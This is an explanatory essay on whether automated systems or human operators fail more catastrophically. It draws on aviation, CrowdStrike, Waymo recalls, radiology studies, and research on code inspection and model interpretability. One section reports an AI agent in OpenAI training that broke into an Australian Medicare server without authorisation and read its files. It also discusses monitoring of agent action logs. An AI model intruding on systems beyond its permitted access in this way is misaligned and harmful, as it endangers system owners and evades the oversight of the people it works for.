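Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would cope if the tail moved on its own. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that these tests did not include a faulty sensor, which sets off several cockpit warnings at once and makes the problem harder to recognise. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within seconds. According to a 2020 investigation by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

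The committee also found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. So at least one person had spotted the weakness by thinking about the design years before anyone died, but Boeing kept it. Later changes allowed MCAS to move the tail about four times as far as Boeing had first planned.

Pilots and regulators knew much less. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS. As a result, the manuals and training for American pilots left it out. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the Ethiopian crash followed less than five months after the first.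 Failures of management and regulation were the main causes, since the software's logic was simple enough for an engineer to question in one sentence.

### An update that reached everyone at once

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a small update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff often had to repair the crashed computers one by one. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies lost about $5.4 billion directly.

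CrowdStrike traced the crash to one part of the program expecting 21 pieces of information when another part supplied only 20. Several updates in the same format had worked since March because none of them used the 21st. The July update did, so Falcon tried to read past the end of the list, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's tests hadn't used the 21st either, and all of them had passed.

A reviewer could have found the fault by comparing two numbers, and CrowdStrike has since automated that check. CrowdStrike sent updates of this kind to all its customers at once. A staged release would have limited the harm even if nobody had found the fault. If only 1% of the computers that crashed had received the update first, about 85,000 would have failed, and the company could have stopped the release.

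No earlier failure of Falcon did comparable harm, so this one update accounts for almost all of its known damage. Falcon also stops attacks, so the outage alone can't show whether the product has done more harm than good.

### Flaws that a whole fleet shared

Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo decided on three recalls of its driverless cars. Each recall covered between 3,000 and 4,000 vehicles, all of which had the flaw that prompted it. Waymo reported the flaws to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its reports describe no injuries, but they are the company's own accounts.

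The school-bus recall resulted from two features that each seemed reasonable. Waymo's cars try not to block buses and other priority vehicles, and they had done so for some time without this problem. A software release on 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new software sometimes classed a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

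Waymo's tests of the new release presumably missed the problem, and it could not have shown up in the miles its cars had driven before August. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October, after cases had become more common. The company updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations, but no car had hit anyone.

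The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The update reached the cars gradually, so some of the five may have involved cars that did not yet have it. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It believed its cars were by then better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. NHTSA asked for more information.

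The second recall concerned floods. On faster roads, a car that detected water too deep to cross might slow down but not stop. An empty Waymo car did this on 20 April 2026, on a road with a 40 mph limit. The recall covers software dating back to March 2022, so the flaw may have been in the fleet for four years before this incident. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted driving in places and weather with a high risk of flooding. This contained the danger, but Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May.

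Waymo's cars also drove at speed into construction zones on freeways. Six did so in Phoenix in April 2026, after passing signs marking the ramps as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and had updated every affected car by 29 June.

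The freeway case shows how hard it can be to fix a shared flaw after seeing only some of its effects. The measures that followed the Phoenix events dealt mainly with planned closures and their signs, and they did not prevent a related mistake in another region a month later. Waymo's crash statistics exclude freeways, so they would not have revealed that mistake.

Reading the logic might have helped with the school buses. A reviewer could have asked what a car should do when the rule about stopping for a bus conflicts with the aim of not blocking it. But the reviewer would also have had to foresee that a change to the prediction software would make the two conflict. Waymo noticed the results before it examined the reasons for them.

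Waymo could respond quickly because it owns the cars and can restrict all of them at once, as it did within hours of the flood. It was slower with the school buses, taking eight weeks from the first known case to the last update. Waymo says the cars could still detect pedestrians during that time, but children's safety depended on that detection working each time a car passed a bus. A company gets a warning of this kind of flaw only if the early results are mild. If the first event had been a collision with a child, this case would have counted as a disaster.

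### A break-in by an AI agent

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from documents the government released to parliament. The agent was supposed to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

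The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file.

The direct harm was small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything or kept a way back in. Marles also said that the system had not been compromised in any way, which is hard to reconcile with an outsider running instructions on the server.

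This case differs from the others because the worst part is what a similar agent might do on a server that controls something more important. It was not the only intrusion. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI had named four Australian agencies whose systems its models accessed in June.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. Break-ins may therefore be extremely rare per run, but the number found is only a minimum because a review can miss cases. The breach also happened during training and evaluation, a stage that people usually think of as safe. An agent can do harm outside a test if it can reach real systems.

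Nobody could have found this fault by reading a hand-written rule, because no programmer had told the agent to break into websites. The evidence was in the record of the agent's actions, and a monitor that read this record as it was written might have raised the alarm in June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and the company told the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Its e-mail went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it a day and a half later. Management alone could explain the long delay, but it could hardly explain the agent's behaviour. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and for its response.

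### Why these cases cannot give a frequency

Most of these cases are well known because they went badly, so they can show how a disaster happens but not how often. Nobody knows, for example, how many other brokers left old code on a server for years and lost nothing. To estimate how often such failures happen, researchers must choose a group of systems before they know how each one turned out, then count the failures. The insurance institute's study of Waymo did something like this by starting from all the miles driven.

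Differences in reporting can also easily make an industry that reports every near miss look more dangerous than one that hides its accidents. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study from the time of the Therac-25, which found that the Food and Drug Administration learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. Waymo, by contrast, filed a recall report after one empty car drove into floodwater.

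The selection of cases also makes inspection look less useful than it is, because a fault that a reviewer found before release never became an accident and so could not appear on this list. Hindsight has the opposite effect, because it makes faults look easier to find. Anyone who knows that CrowdStrike's program crashed over a 21st item can find the mismatch in minutes, but a reviewer in early 2024 would have had to pick it out from everything else in the program. The Boeing engineer's question is better evidence, because the engineer asked it before the crashes.

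Inspectors also need to check whether a system's specification is safe. If they only check that the code matches it, they would miss mistakes in the requirements, such as a situation the designers left out. Leveson and Turner wrote that most computer-related accidents come from such mistakes, and they considered the Therac-25 unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. Mistakes in the requirements also explain the MCAS failure and, at least in part, Waymo's school-bus and flood recalls.

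In the older cases, people often had a warning before most of the harm. Four of the Therac-25 overdoses came after a regulator had asked for an independent check, 157 of the 346 deaths on the MAX came after the first crash, and Knight's 97 e-mails arrived before the market opened. No one needed to understand an opaque system to act on these warnings. The cases are therefore strong evidence for interlocks, staged releases and a quick way to stop every copy of a system, but much weaker evidence that hidden reasoning causes catastrophes, because people wrote most of the software involved and could have read it.

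## Do human operators fail less badly than machines?

The disasters in those cases are a reason not to replace human operators only if humans cause fewer or smaller disasters. Some of the best-known stories about human operators suggest that they do, and others suggest the opposite.

### Noticing that something makes no sense

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had overnight command of a bunker that watched for American nuclear missiles. The warning system reported one launch, then four more. Petrov's job was to alert his superiors so that they could strike back, but he decided that the alarm was false. Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022) quotes his later explanation that "when people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles". He had to wait about 23 minutes, until the missiles would have landed, to find out whether he was right.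 A satellite had registered sunlight on the tops of clouds as a launch, and according to RFE/RL, the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

Petrov doubted the warning because of something that was not in the satellite data. He knew what an attack would be for, and five missiles would not achieve it. A programmer could have written a rule to doubt small attacks, but only by anticipating the situation. The same kind of common sense applied in 1960, when American radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon and reported a huge Soviet attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York at the time, which made a real attack unlikely.

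The Petrov story is weaker evidence for people in general than it seems. Petrov believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. If he was right, the outcome depended on who was working that night. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had passed on the warning. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, an officer on a Soviet submarine stopped a catastrophe by refusing to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo, but the danger arose because the captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire it.

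### How rarely people make a fatal mistake

Ordinary drivers and pilots rarely make fatal mistakes. The US has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal mistake in about 10 billion decisions. Airlines flew 38.7 million flights in 2025 and had eight fatal accidents, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). If each flight gives the pilots 100 chances to crash, they caused a fatal accident at most once in about 480 million chances. Human operators looked far more reliable than AI in 2022, because even a very good neural network might fail once in tens of thousands of attempts.

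The figure of 100 decisions is a guess, though, and it cancels out in any comparison of people and machines over the same miles. Most mistakes also don't kill anyone. The human crash rate in the insurance institute's study, about four per million miles, is several hundred times the national death rate per mile. Brakes, crash barriers, airbags and the quick reactions of other drivers help keep mistakes from becoming deaths, and they would help a machine too. The calculation does show how hard it is to match the human record on deaths, which is also where Waymo's evidence is thinnest.

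People also make most of their mistakes separately, unlike cars that run the same software, and they can sometimes cope with a fault that no designer planned for. In July 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which left the crew without normal flight controls. The crew had no procedure for this because the designers had considered it practically impossible. With help from an instructor travelling as a passenger, they steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing.

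### Rare diseases

Radiology offers a more systematic test of how people handle unusual cases. Some experts expected radiologists to keep an advantage on rare diseases, since people can learn from a few examples while AI programs usually need many. *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail* (Agarwal, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared 227 radiologists with the AI program CheXzero on chest X-rays from 324 cases. CheXzero learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, so it did not need labelled examples of each disease.

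The researchers measured how often each reader put two patients in the same order of risk as a panel of chest specialists did. Guessing would score 0.5. Across 79 diseases, the radiologists averaged 0.58 and CheXzero averaged 0.67. In a closer analysis of 12 of the diseases, CheXzero also scored higher than the radiologists on the four rarest.

This is evidence against a general human advantage on rare cases, but the scores measure how well patients were ranked rather than how well they were diagnosed. For 45 of the 79 diseases, the panel thought no patient in the sample was more likely than not to be ill, so those scores reflect how doubtful or healthy patients were ordered. Some of Agarwal and colleagues' conclusions also changed when they used a different measure.

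In a later test, *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), Datta and colleagues reported that qualified radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of 50 hard cases, compared with 30% for GPT-5, then a leading general-purpose model. Within about two months a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had reached roughly 51%, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

A radiology test, even one that includes very rare diseases, covers problems already described in textbooks. It cannot show whether humans or machines better handle unfamiliar problems like Petrov's alarm and the DC-10's engine failure.

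### Tenerife and Germanwings

The deadliest accident in aviation involved human error rather than faulty software. On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. A bomb at another airport had forced both aircraft to divert there, and low cloud hid them from the control tower and from each other. The KLM captain began his take-off without clearance while the Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway.

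Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation asked in *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) how such an experienced pilot could make so basic an error after repeated warnings. The investigators pointed to several ordinary pressures. The captain risked breaking strict new Dutch limits on working hours if he waited, and the weather was getting worse. Two radio messages that could have stopped him overlapped, making both hard to hear.

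The KLM cockpit also had two other people who could have stopped the take-off. The flight engineer asked, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain answered with an emphatic yes, and the aircraft collided about 13 seconds later. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, investigators thought the captain's great prestige might have kept the other two from objecting again. A crew of three is a weak safeguard if two defer to the one who is wrong, just as a second AI model is a weak check if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

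On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He waited until he was alone in the cockpit, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend. Attempts to open the door failed because it was built to keep intruders out. Two weeks earlier, a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the authorities, and the airline did not receive all of his sick notes. BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings* concluded that the medical certification system failed because it relied on pilots to report their own illnesses.

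So people also have rare, severe failures, some of them from motives that an autopilot doesn't have. The damage is usually limited to what one person controls, which in these cases was one or two aircraft. That limit comes from the job, and it would not have protected anyone if Petrov had made the wrong choice. A machine that controls a single aircraft and shares no flaw with other machines can likewise do no more damage than a pilot.

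### Did automation make flying safer?

Aviation has decades of data on what happens when machines take over more of an operator's work. Fortune's *Is it safe to fly now* (2025) describes a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, who estimated that the risk of death fell 39-fold, from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

More automated aircraft also have fewer fatal accidents than less automated ones. The newest generation of airliners, which began with the Airbus A320 in 1988, is "fly-by-wire", meaning that computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and normally block those that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. According to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026), these aircraft had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights over the past ten years, about a third of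 the previous generation's rate. Airbus' *Accident Rates* credits the protection from unsafe commands with helping to cut fatal accidents from loss of control by 91%, and lists no such accidents for the newest generation in the past decade.

Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of the newest generation's flights in 2025, according to its *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°*. Newer aircraft also tend to have newer engines and better navigation equipment. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which automation helped to cause, presumably count against the older generation, because the MAX is not a full fly-by-wire aircraft. Counting them against the newest generation instead would narrow the gap but not close it.

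The timing also suggests that automation is only part of the explanation. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk of death has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s, so the improvement began about twenty years before the A320 entered service. Over the same period, airlines adopted alarms that warn of approaching ground, trained crews to challenge a captain's mistakes, and learned from thorough investigations of each crash. Airbus's accident rate also excludes suicide and sabotage, so it omits the Germanwings crash. It does not yet count the Air India crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators have not settled the cause.

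All of these aircraft had pilots, so the record is good evidence for giving pilots more automation, but it doesn't show what would happen without pilots.

### Keeping a person in reserve

If people and machines fail in different ways, one compromise is to let the machine do the work and keep a person ready to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is harder than it sounds. She wrote mainly about factories and power stations, but her argument applies to any operator who watches a machine.

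Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. People who no longer do the routine work lose physical skills and forget knowledge they don't use. Yet something has usually gone wrong by the time they have to take over, so they need to be more skilled than average. They also need to know what the process has been doing, and in an emergency they have little time to find out. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it.

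Watching for the emergency is difficult too. Even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect the emergency instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to judge which of its decisions are wrong.

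Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training people, because they so rarely have to step in. She suggested giving operators some time at the controls on each shift, or practice in a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. She recommended that the machine shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap, which works for a factory but not for an aircraft in flight. Thirty years later, the review *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the problems remained.

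The crash of Air France flight 447 followed her description closely. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots in control while the captain was resting. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the aircraft would have stayed practically level if the pilots had not pulled or pushed on the controls. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply. In less than a minute the aircraft began to stall, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

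The airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. The aircraft also displayed no message that the speed readings disagreed, although its computers had detected the disagreement. The stall warning switched off when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the right response, pushing the nose down, could make it start again.

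Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise before and kept control, often without following the official procedure. But they too tended to dismiss stall warnings as false, and BEA judged that another crew might well have failed to react to the first warning, as this one did. Human errors are therefore not always independent, because pilots with the same training can have the same gap in it. This gap went unnoticed because earlier flights had ended well.

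Courts have disagreed about how much of this to blame on the pilots. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter, three years after a lower court cleared them. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reported that prosecutors focused on poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. Both companies are appealing, and Airbus (2026) objects that investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019.

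### Trusting the machine too much

The pilots of flight 447 had to take over because the autopilot disconnected. When an automated system is wrong but keeps running with no sign of trouble, the human backup faces a different problem, automation bias. This is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. *Summary of "AI Safety and Automation Bias"*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on cases involving Tesla drivers, airline pilots and missile crews. It concludes that having a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

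Experiments show that even experienced doctors can be much less accurate when an AI's suggestions are wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell less, from 82% to 46%. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 85% on diagnostic cases when the AI's suggestions contained no deliberate errors, and 73% when half of them did.

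The bias may get worse as machines improve, up to a point. Cook argues in *The valley of medium reliability* that people prepare for a system that often fails, and need little preparation for one that almost never does. The dangerous systems are in between, because they work well enough that people stop checking them. His examples are everyday systems such as satellite navigation, but the Therac-25 technicians also had good reason to trust a machine that had treated hundreds of patients safely.

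*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the broadest study of people working with AI, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The pair tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The losses appeared mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, as an operator's work does.

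The Swedish mammography trial fits the more encouraging half of this result, but it never tested AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

These studies mostly measure average performance, but an authority might accept a somewhat worse average in exchange for fewer disasters. In the thousand-operator example, the machine's ordinary errors did 100 units of harm a year and its rare shared failure added an expected 1,000. If human supervisors interfere so often that ordinary harm doubles to 200, but also stop half of the disasters, expected harm falls from 1,100 to 700. If they stop only one disaster in ten, it stays at 1,100. Hardly any experiments measure what fraction of disasters supervisors stop, because such events are too rare to stage often and people behave differently when they expect one.

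### Is human reasoning any less hidden?

Nobody can directly observe how a pilot reaches a decision, yet people who object to handing control to a machine often say that nobody knows how it reaches its decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics apply a double standard. When a judge or a doctor explains a decision in terms of beliefs and aims, other people accept the explanation without asking which brain cells fired. Zerilli and colleagues think it unreasonable to demand much more detail from an algorithm.

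Human explanations may not even be true. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed the evidence and concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory about why someone would choose that way, rather than by observing their own thinking. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, no one mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

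A choice between identical stockings is an extreme case because there is no good reason to prefer one pair. A driver who says she braked because a child ran into the road is probably right. The finding still weakens any claim that human operators are safer because they can explain themselves. It does not make a machine's explanations more reliable, so one possible response is to trust both human and machine explanations less.

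A better defence of the double standard is that people already know a great deal about how humans fail. In a driving test, for example, twenty miles without a crash rules out only crash rates above about one per seven miles, by the 3/p rule. Examiners can license a new driver on such thin evidence because their prior confidence is high. The candidate sees, fears and learns much as millions of earlier drivers did, so nobody needs to test whether a sticker on a stop sign will make her mistake it for something else. Cook points out that engineers learned to make systems foolproof by watching people make mistakes, and artificial systems make different ones. Training and licensing further narrow the range of likely human failures by removing some of the people who would do worst.

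Licensing can miss a dangerous person, as it did in the Germanwings case, and training can leave many people with the same gap, as flight 447 showed. This defence also weakens as machines build up their own records. Waymo's cars have now driven far more miles than any examiner could require, although those miles are spread across many versions of the software.

The difference in scale is harder to answer. Because a whole fleet can share one hidden flaw, it is reasonable to examine its software more closely than any one driver's thinking. This is also more practical, because engineers can run a copy of a program through the same situation a thousand times, with small changes, to find out what caused its decision. Nobody could have repeated the KLM captain's takeoff that way, with a little less cloud or a bolder flight engineer, to find out what made him go.

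## Does examining how a system decides find faults that testing misses?

Engineers can examine how a program makes decisions in a way they cannot with a pilot. This helps an authority only if it finds faults that testing would have missed. The best-known example comes from the 1990s, when several medical models predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it.

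### A true pattern that could have killed patients

A large research project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patient records, they scored 0.86 for ranking patients by risk, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

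Another program in the project produced rules that people could read, and one rule gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the rule reflected a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

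Testing the models' accuracy could not expose this fault. Researchers test such a model on records they kept out of the training data, but those records came from the same hospitals. The patients with asthma in them had also received intensive care and mostly survived, so a prediction of low risk counted as correct. It would become wrong only when doctors acted on it and sent these patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

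Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they don't. A model trained on records from hospitals that gave these patients intensive care would predict 5%, and a million more records from the same hospitals would confirm that prediction. If doctors then sent 1,000 of these patients home, about 200 would die instead of 50. A clinical trial could reveal the difference, but some patients might die during it.

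The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma fault in a neural network, but they decided against using the network on patients because they couldn't read it and so couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but there they could fix it by changing one number.

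Later work suggests they were right to worry. Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 patients from the same project to build a model that adds up a separate risk score for each fact about a patient, such as age or temperature, plus a few scores for pairs of facts. A doctor can view each score as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably also because they got earlier or better care. The rule-based program of the 1990s had produced no rule about chest pain, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, so nobody had noticed that pattern. The readable model was about as accurate as a neural network, so in this case the hospitals would have lost little accuracy by insisting on a readable model.

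Reading a model helps only if the reader knows something the data don't show. Doctors could reject the asthma rule because they already knew asthma was dangerous. The same model showed the risk jumping at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could only guess that the first jump might reflect retirement and the second might be an accident of the data.

Whether a pattern is a fault also depends on what people use the model for. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the uncorrected pneumonia model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under existing care. Size also makes a model harder to examine. A second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital, had more than 4,000 graphs, so Caruana and colleagues examined the six most important for each of three patients.

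### Reading code against running it

Researchers have directly compared inspection and testing on hand-written programs. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, asked 32 professional programmers and 42 students to look for faults in small programs, such as a text formatter and a plotting routine. The four programs had 34 faults in total, many of them made by the original programmers.

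Each participant used three methods, on a different program each time:

- Code reading: work out what each part of the program does, put the parts together and compare the result with the specification, without running anything.
- Functional testing: choose inputs by studying the specification, run the program and check what it does.
- Structural testing: choose inputs that make the program execute every statement at least once, then check the results against the specification.

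The professionals found an average of 1.24 more faults per program by reading code than by using the two kinds of testing, and 1.49 more per hour. They had expected functional testing, which they mostly used at work, to be the most effective. The students' results supported reading less strongly. In one group, reading did as well as functional testing and better than structural testing, and in the other, all three methods did equally well. Earlier experiments by other researchers also had mixed results, and in one of them reading did worse than functional testing.

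One reason testing did badly is that testers overlooked faults in the output, reporting only about 70% of those their own tests had made visible. The professionals also estimated what share of the faults they had found. The readers' estimates closely tracked the true figures, while the functional testers' estimates were unrelated to them. An authority would find this useful when deciding how much weight to give an inspector's report.

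Readers found more mistakes in how parts of a program pass data to one another, while functional testers found more cases in which the program took the wrong path, which is a good argument for using both methods. The experiment is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because it counted ordinary faults in small programs without weighing their severity. It also left out mistakes in the requirements, which caused several of the worst accidents described earlier.

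Large programs are harder to read, and testing has found many faults in them that readers missed. A compiler translates what programmers write into instructions a computer can carry out, so a fault in it can break software whose own code is correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had translated the program incorrectly.

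Over three years they reported more than 325 unknown bugs. They found bugs in every compiler they tested, including several that engineers use for safety-critical equipment. Many were in GCC and LLVM, open-source compilers whose developers already ran large sets of tests. Adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's own tests raised the share of its code that the tests executed from 75.1% to only 75.6%. Whether a test executes a line of code is therefore a poor guide to whether it would reveal a fault in that line.

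Csmith's method would miss a mistake that all the compilers made in the same way. Knight and Leveson's experiment gave reason to fear such mistakes, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They suggest this is because compilers work so differently inside.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification for every possible input, written so that a computer can check each step. Engineers first state exactly what the program should do. For a compiler, this is roughly that the translated program should behave as the original would. The engineers then show that each change the compiler can make preserves the behaviour of any program it translates. Because the proof covers every input, including those nobody has imagined, it can give assurance about events too rare ever to appear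 in a test, which the 3/p rule cannot.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct, with Csmith. They found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in an early stage that the proof did not cover, and none in the middle stages, where every other compiler they tested had bugs. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to some of the early stage. By early 2011 they had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its latest development version was the only compiler in which they could not find a wrong translation.

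They also found a fault that the proof could not have caught. CompCert's formal description of one type of processor left out a limit on the size of a certain number, so the compiler could produce an instruction with a number too large to fit. The proof was valid for the processor as described, which differed slightly from the real one. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, which prevented any harm.

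A mistake of this kind can do much more damage when the specification describes the physical world. Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* gives a simplified account of an Airbus A320 that landed in Warsaw in 1993. The software had to prevent the pilots from using reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, while they were still in the air. Its written requirement was to block reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning. On the wet runway the tyres slid over the water without turning, so the software blocked reverse thrust and the aircraft ran off the end.

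The software met its requirement, so a proof against that requirement would have succeeded. Jackson suggests that engineers might have caught the mistake if they had written the requirement in terms of the aircraft being on the ground. They would then have had to ask whether a landed aircraft's wheels always turn, a question that requires knowledge of runways more than of code.

Proof is also much harder to apply to a trained network. Nobody can state exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so engineers lack the complete specification they would need to prove that a network recognises one.

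### A shortcut in the X-rays

Without a proof, people can still try to find out what a network responds to. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained an image network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from one system and about 1% of those from the other. The network scored 0.93 on new X-rays from these two systems and 0.82 on X-rays from a third source, using the same ranking scale as for the pneumonia models.

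The researchers then found that a network could identify which of the two hospital systems an X-ray came from, with more than 99.9% accuracy. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.86. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the network highlighted the corners of some X-rays, where technicians place metal markers to show left and right. The network was apparently using signs of where the patient was as well as signs of disease.

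Testing found this fault, and inspection helped to explain it. But the test worked only because the researchers also had X-rays from outside the first two hospital systems. Without those, they would have seen an excellent score, and the highlighted corners might have been the only warning.

### Explanations that mislead

Such maps can also give false reassurance. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods of making them by replacing a trained image network's learned numbers with random ones, a layer at a time, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. A map that showed what the network had learned should then have changed completely. Some methods produced maps that did, but others produced maps that hardly changed even with several layers scrambled. Those methods were mostly tracing edges in the picture, so a neatly highlighted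 outline of a bird would not have shown an inspector what the network had learned.

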